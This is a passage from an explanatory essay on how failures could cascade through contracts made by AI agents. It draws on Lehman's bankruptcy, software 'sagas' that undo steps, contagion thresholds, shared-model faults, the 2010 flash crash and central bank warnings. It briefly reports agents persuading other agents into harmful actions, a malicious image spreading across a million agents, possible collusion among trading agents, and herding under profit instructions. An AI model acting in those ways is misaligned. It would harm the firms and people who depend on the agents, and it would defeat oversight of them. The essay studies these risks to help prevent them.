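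In 2011, Lehman proposed a common set of valuation rules for thirteen large financial groups, which held most of the trades still in dispute. Fleming and Sarkar think using uniform methods for many claims helped settle them. Trades that went through a clearing house were much easier to unwind. Clearing houses restricted Lehman's access within hours and settled most of its positions without large losses to themselves, though Lehman lost heavily on some of them.

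Outside creditors eventually recovered about 31% of what Lehman owed them, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (2019). Adjusted for the years they waited, the recovery was between 21% and 26%. The delay also helped creditors, because the assets Lehman still owned rose in price as the economy recovered. Creditors of the largest derivatives subsidiary got 40%, while those of several smaller ones were repaid in full. This difference was partly due to a compromise that moved money from the subsidiaries' creditors to the parent's.

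Metrick (2019) concludes in *The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy G* that the rush to leave the contracts reduced the value of what remained and worsened contagion. Better planning might have helped, but Lehman's managers avoided planning for bankruptcy, partly because they feared that planning would cause it.

### Making everyone wait

US regulators responded with rules that briefly stop such a rush. Under two US laws for handling failing financial firms, the authorities can suspend trading partners' rights to terminate until 5 p.m. on the next business day and use that time to move the contracts to a sound company. If they succeed, the contracts continue.

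A foreign trading partner might have argued that American law did not bind it. The Federal Reserve therefore required the largest banks to write acceptance of the suspension into their contracts, in *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important US Banking Organizations* (Federal Register, 2017). Rewriting each contract separately would have taken a long time, so the derivatives industry's trade body, ISDA (2018), published a protocol that lets firms amend all their covered contracts by signing up to a single document.

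Agents' contracts could include a similar clause from the start. The pause would have to stop deadlines as well as terminations. Suppose a one-day pause meant to protect the assembler begins on Thursday morning, and the parts maker's promise to the assembler lapses that night unless somebody has booked a carrier. If the pause blocks new bookings but doesn't stop the deadline, the assembler loses its parts.

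Someone would also need the authority to start the pause. If any party could start it, a debtor could use it to avoid paying. A pause can also do damage, since a caterer whose ingredients are spoiling can't wait a day. It might make sense to suspend payments and terminations but let deliveries continue, and to guarantee suppliers payment for anything they deliver during the pause.

### Undoing the steps in software

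Lehman's contracts ended in cash settlements, but an agent might instead try to reverse what it has done. A database can do this with a rollback, which restores the data to exactly its state before an operation began. Databases often lock other users out of the affected data until the operation finishes, which is impractical for a deal that takes days.

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long operation into short ones and gives each a compensating action that undoes its effects. Suppose the assembler's agent books a carrier, buys parts and then takes a deposit from the retailer, but the factory can't make the lamps. The agent refunds the deposit, returns the parts and cancels the carrier, in that order. If it cancelled the carrier first, it would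 have no carrier to return the parts.

Several systems have adapted sagas to agents built on language models:

- *SagaLLM* (2025) saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind each step, along with a map of which steps depend on which, and uses them to run the compensating actions.
- *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes software that waits for each outside action to finish before starting another. If the operation fails, it undoes the finished actions in reverse order.
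- *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises SagaLLM for asking a language model to find the right compensating action and the details it needs, because the model may make them up. An agent that refunded the wrong customer would add a second problem to the first.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a correct compensating action can conflict with what other agents have done since. Suppose one of the parts maker's agents cancels a sale and puts 60 switches back in stock, and another agent then promises them to a new customer. If the first agent tries to reverse its cancellation, the switches are no longer available.

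### What nobody can take back

*Agent libOS* (2026) reviews methods of this kind and concludes that restoring an agent's own records is not enough to undo its effects on outside systems. The agent may no longer have a record of an order it placed, but the supplier will still ship the goods. The table shows what different steps in the lamp chain would leave behind.

| What the assembler's agent did | How to compensate | What remains |
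|---|---|---|
| Recorded a draft order in its own files | Delete it | Nothing |
| Booked a carrier | Cancel the booking | Perhaps a fee, and the other jobs that the carrier turned down |
| Had lamps shipped to the retailer | Ship them back | Transport costs, lost time and perhaps damage |
| Sent the parts maker a secret design | Get a promise not to use it | The parts maker's knowledge of the design |
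| Told the retailer that the lamps were coming | Send a correction | Whatever the retailer has already promised its own customers |

The last two rows are the hardest to unwind because they concern what other people know and how they have acted on it. A firm can pay damages for a leaked secret, but it can't make a competitor forget it. A correction also doesn't release the retailer from its promises to its customers, who made no mistake.

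*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives an example of how stopping an agent can cause a loss. A person's agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the person will lose the deposit if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. Security software correctly refuses and halts the process, so the person loses the deposit. A human tenant could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

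Bhatia and Neuman suggest that software should ask the person before it aborts in such a case. They also propose attaching a compensating action to each permission an agent passes on. An agent at another company would then receive the authority to take a step together with instructions for undoing it. But they note that the law hasn't settled which company would have to carry out the remedy. They also worry that developers will check less carefully if mistakes are easy to reverse, although nobody has measured this effect in such systems.

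### Who bears what is left

A refund is itself a debt, and the firm that owes it may have spent the money. Suppose the retailer pays the assembler $2,000 in advance for lamps. The assembler pays the parts maker $1,200, and the parts maker spends $800 of that on copper, which it cuts to size and can't resell. The retailer then discovers that its agent ordered the wrong lamps, and all three firms agree to undo the deal. The copper supplier did nothing wrong and keeps its $800.

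| | Nobody has other money | The parts maker has another $800 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts maker refunds the assembler (owes $1,200) | $400 | $1,200 |
| Assembler refunds the retailer (owes $2,000) | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Who bears the $800 loss | Retailer | Parts maker |

The compensating actions are the same in both columns. The retailer, whose agent made the mistake, bears the loss only because the other firms have no money to refund. If the parts maker has savings, it pays for an error that wasn't its own. The firms could avoid this by agreeing in advance that whoever causes a cancellation bears the costs that others can't recover. If no single firm is to blame, the firms could share the loss equally or in proportion to what each expected to earn.

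Any such rule needs someone who can apply it to everyone. Kuwait's courts could base their decisions about all the traders on one calculation. Lehman's failure involved the insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions, and firms whose agents trade across borders would face the same difficulty. These firms could name the same arbitrator in all their contracts, but the clause would not bind a supplier that signed a contract without it.

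The arbitrator would also need a complete record. Lehman's own reports gave at least three different figures for the number of its derivatives trades, from 906,000 to 1,178,000. The register of open commitments described earlier would be a much better starting point, provided that the firms also recorded every amendment and private settlement. Otherwise the arbitrator would soon face the same problems as the judge in the Equitas case, and might have to estimate what each firm owed.

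## Could such a cascade become a catastrophe?

An arbitrator can estimate what each firm owes after a network fails, but that is little help to a hospital that has run out of medicine. A cascade would be a catastrophe if many people went without food, medicine, power or wages for long enough to suffer lasting harm. Agents' contracts have caused nothing of the kind so far. The argument that they could has four steps:

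1. Essential services come to depend on deals between agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect this to happen largely by accident. On the current path, they argue, a vast economy of trading agents will grow up with close ties to the human one, so a crisis among agents could spill over.
2. The agents go wrong together. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that only a few developers can afford to build the most advanced models, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones.
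3. Failures spread faster than people can respond. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be in place beforehand.
4. Nobody can stop the whole network. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other. In one version, governments want to shut it down but would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

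Critch's story also explains how the first step could happen without anyone choosing it. Companies that automate less fall behind their competitors, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. But the contracts in the story keep working. The companies keep trading and gradually use up the land, water and air that people need to survive, and people can't stop the network. The danger in a cascade is that the network stops and people can't restart it.

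### When one failure keeps spreading

Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average. As long as *R* is below 1, the average total, counting the first failure, follows the same formula as the forced crypto sales described earlier:

$$1+R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

The total is 5 when *R* is 0.8, and 20 when it is 0.95. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, so a cascade may continue until it runs out of firms or somebody intervenes. (It may also die out early by chance.)

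*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, applies this threshold to AI agents. It models agents that pass harmful behaviour to one another, such as the effects of a security breach, so applying the model to broken contracts is an analogy.

In this model, *R* is the number of other agents a failure could reach, multiplied by the chance that it brings each of them down. With eight contacts and a 10% chance for each, *R* is 0.8. If agents double their contacts and the chance stays at 10%, *R* rises to 1.6. In a very large random network, one failure then has about a 64% chance of starting a major outbreak, which would reach about 64% of the agents.

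The chance may change, though. In Jackson and Pernoud's lending example, a bank with more borrowers lends less to each, so each default does it less harm. But a false delivery notice is just as false however many agents receive it, so extra links are more dangerous for errors than for debts.

Failures can also travel by several routes. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as a shared tool, from messages by which one agent persuades another to take a harmful action. Suppose each failure causes, on average, 0.8 more through technical links and 0.4 more through messages. Neither route could sustain a cascade by itself, but together they produce 1.2 new failures for each failure, and an outbreak could reach about 31% of the network. This assumes that an agent that fails through one route can spread the failure through both. A regulator who counted only missed payments between firms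 could similarly underestimate the risk, because missed deliveries and alarming messages also spread trouble.

Dividing the network into ten equal groups with no links between them would limit an outbreak from a single starting point to a tenth of its former size. But the groups would have to be separated on every route an outbreak could take. Firms that stopped lending across groups but kept sharing news would still be vulnerable to a panic.

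Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *R* for agents' contracts. For forced crypto sales on Hyperliquid, the equivalent figure peaked at about 0.2, far below the threshold. But *R* can rise during a crisis, because a firm that has absorbed one loss is less able to absorb another.

### What shared models change

Suppose 10,000 firms each use an agent that has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about 100 firms are affected on a typical day, and almost never more than 150. If all the agents run on one model and the error lies in the model itself, the average is still 100 firms a day, but nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 10,000 firms are affected at once.

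In the second case, every firm would fail even if *R* were zero, so a low *R* offers no protection against a shared fault. Neither does dividing the network into groups that use the same model. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more agents doesn't remove this risk either. In their example, the average harm per agent is 0.18, where 1 is the harm from a shared shock. Over the worst 5% of cases, the average stays at about 0.75 however many agents there are. Without the shared shock, that figure would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

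Shared models can also raise *R*, since an error or attack that affects one agent will probably affect its neighbours. If each agent has eight contacts, raising the chance of passing on a failure from 10% to 15% raises *R* from 0.8 to 1.2, above the threshold of 1.

A shared fault can also be hard to notice. If an assembler asks three agents to check a contract and all three have the same blind spot, its manager sees three approvals. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a failure can look just like genuine agreement to a person watching the outputs.

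Using a variety of AI models would reduce these risks, but agents that copy each other can still fail together. Suppose that in calm times each agent adds 20% of the others' average withdrawal to its own, and that in a panic it adds 60%. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the average withdrawal then doubles during the panic, even if every agent uses a different AI model and none has a new reason of its own to withdraw.

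We don't know whether agents follow the crowd more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that repeated a classic test of herding with language models, though not under stress. The models followed their own private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the financial professionals who took the original test. That is reassuring, but models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

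Agents also share the computer services that models run on. On 20 October 2025, a breakdown at Amazon's cloud service cut off critical services for many unrelated users, and Woods (2025) counts three more such outages at large providers in about a month. These cases show that one fault can reach firms with no contracts between them. But most services came back within a day, so the outages are much better evidence of shared failure than of lasting harm.

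### Speed, and who can press pause

Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a warning about markets that move faster than people can react. According to a joint report by the two main US market regulators later that year, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the US stock market. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200.

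The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Some shares went on falling for several minutes, and a few changed hands for a cent. By about three o'clock most prices were back near their earlier levels. (Other researchers dispute how much the original program contributed to the crash.)

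The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, because the prices had been at least 60% away from those just before the crash. This fixed many obvious errors, but it could also cancel a trader's purchase without cancelling the resale. Suppose a trader bought a share for $30 that had been worth $100, and resold it for $50. The exchanges would have cancelled the purchase, which was 70% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 50% below. The trader would have had to buy another share for about $100 to deliver it for $50.

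The crash supports the third step of the argument, since no committee could have met in time to stop it. But it counts against the fourth, because the futures exchange had authority over every trade in those contracts and had installed the pause in advance. Agents that trade through one marketplace could have the same protection. Reid and colleagues point out, however, that agents on the open internet operate with no central governing authority, and that no single organisation has the means to control failures there.

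The faster a cascade moves, the less people can do about it, though speed alone doesn't determine whether it grows. Suppose each failure causes two more. If each step takes a day, about 1,000 more firms fail on the tenth day, and people have over a week to find money, call suppliers and lower *R*. If each step takes a minute, those firms fail in the tenth minute. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single malicious image spread through a network of up to a million AI agents. The number of steps this took grew only slowly with the size of the network. The experiment was a deliberate attack and involved no contracts, but it shows how little warning there might be.

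### Why the damage might stay limited

AI agents still make few contracts with each other, and most of those that can be counted are for small purchases. A cascade among them today would probably be a nuisance. But the number of contracts is a poor measure of how much depends on them. A hospital could buy thousands of office supplies through agents with little risk, yet a single agent-made contract for oxygen could put it in serious danger if it failed.

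Another reply is that debts mostly move wealth around, so their total can far exceed the real loss, as it did after Piper Alpha. This reply is weaker when default itself is costly, and it hardly applies to deliveries. If insulin spoils because a carrier's agent is waiting for payment, nobody gains what the patients lose, and interest can't make up for a week without insulin as it can for a week's delay in payment.

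Insolvency law also limits losses. Shareholders in a company normally lose only what they invested, and a court can temporarily stop creditors from collecting while a viable business keeps running. Some countries have extra rules to keep essential services running when a provider fails. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, a court appointed administrators to run it, and more than 1.5 million customers kept their gas and electricity.

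Bulb, however, sold energy that other companies produced and delivered, and the power stations and cables were all working. A court can protect a company's money and contracts, but it can't supply a missing part. Insolvency can even reduce supplies, because in the United States a seller that learns its buyer is insolvent may generally refuse to deliver except for cash. Even a court that acts quickly takes hours or days, which is slow compared with a network of agents.

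Governments have suspended obligations when ordinary law was too slow. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain let debtors postpone many payments for a month, and later extended the delay. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week to stop a run, and depositors returned much of their cash after the banks reopened. A government could similarly suspend debts between agents if their software could recognise the order, though the order might not bind firms abroad.

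Deliveries are again a harder problem than payments. The British order of 1914 exempted wages, which workers could hardly wait a month for, and a patient on dialysis can't wait even a week for treatment. A pause that stopped payments but not deliveries, like the one suggested earlier for agents' contracts, would help. But the government would need to know which deliveries were essential, and the firms would need people who could arrange them if the agents weren't working.

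Given these replies, unpaid debts alone seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The replies give much less reason to dismiss the risk of a shared fault that interrupts essential deliveries for longer than stocks last. If agents stop working for three days, a hospital with a week's supplies has time to find another way to order, but one with a single day's supplies may not. The same fault becomes far more dangerous if agents make ordering so reliable that hospitals keep less in stock and stop training people to order by hand.

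Preventing such a fault matters more when the harm is permanent. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if a harmful action is complete before anyone can review it, better detection does not reduce that harm. They assume this in the proof, so the result is not surprising, but it is still a useful warning against relying on a system like the one that cancelled trades in 2010, because some harms, such as a missed operation, cannot be reversed the way a share sale can.

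### What officials say

Official assessments so far mostly concern finance. In a November 2026 review, the Bank of England found that agents still play a limited role in the financial functions that the wider economy depends on, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank also warned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if every agent worked as intended.

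In a survey that the Bank and Britain's financial regulator published in October, the share of financial firms using agents depended heavily on the definition of an agent. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. On another question, 46% said they had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

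Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told other central bankers in June that requiring a person to approve everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). The Bank is considering market-wide "kill switches" that would stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. The second idea would be particularly valuable outside finance, where stopping everything could itself be the harm. Breeden's speech, *Agents of change* (2026), also calls for central banks to cooperate globally. Passages quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon list open questions about purchases by agents, including how a user can consent to several transactions at once and who is liable for mistakes.

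Other officials share some of these worries. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond, and pointed to traders' reliance on a small group of models with overlapping training data. The European Central Bank's vice president, Boris Vujčić, expressed concern about the concentration of technology providers, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents might collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

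These are mostly warnings about what could happen, and evidence is only beginning to emerge. The Bank of England is testing whether AI systems would sell together in a crisis, and is simulating markets in which agents manage investments. Policy on shared suppliers has moved more slowly. In April, a British parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers by the end of 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

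### Which numbers would show the risk rising

Nagaraj and Lee suggest tracking how heavily agents rely on the same few models, how many steps they take between human checks, and how freely they can send each other instructions. Hammond and colleagues would also monitor how many interactions involve only AI systems, and how central those systems are to the network. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents. The table combines some of these measures with others that follow from the argument about physical services.

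| What to measure | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|
| Share of essential supplies that only agents can order | It rises, and fewer firms keep staff who could take over |
| Days of stock at hospitals, food shops and fuel depots | Stocks would run out before firms could replace a failed agent service |
| Share of agents that use the most common model | It rises, especially among firms that provide the same service |
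| Further failures caused by each failure (*R*) | It approaches 1, or rises sharply in bad weeks |
| Time for an error to reach half the agents | It is shorter than the time needed to trigger a pause |
| Share of agents' contracts that somebody has authority to pause | It falls as agents trade outside supervised marketplaces |

Regulators could roughly estimate *R* from past incidents. If each incident starts with one failure and *R* is below 1, the average incident involves 1/(1−*R*) firms. *R* would be about 0.5 if the average were two firms and about 0.75 if it were four.

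A fault that hits four firms at once, however, looks the same in these figures as one that starts at one firm and spreads to three others. Simultaneous faults would call for more varied models, while spreading faults would call for fewer or weaker links. Nagaraj and Lee warn that totals alone can't separate such causes, and suggest deliberately varying which agents can contact each other. Smaller incidents in the groups with fewer contacts would be good evidence that failures had been spreading from agent to agent.
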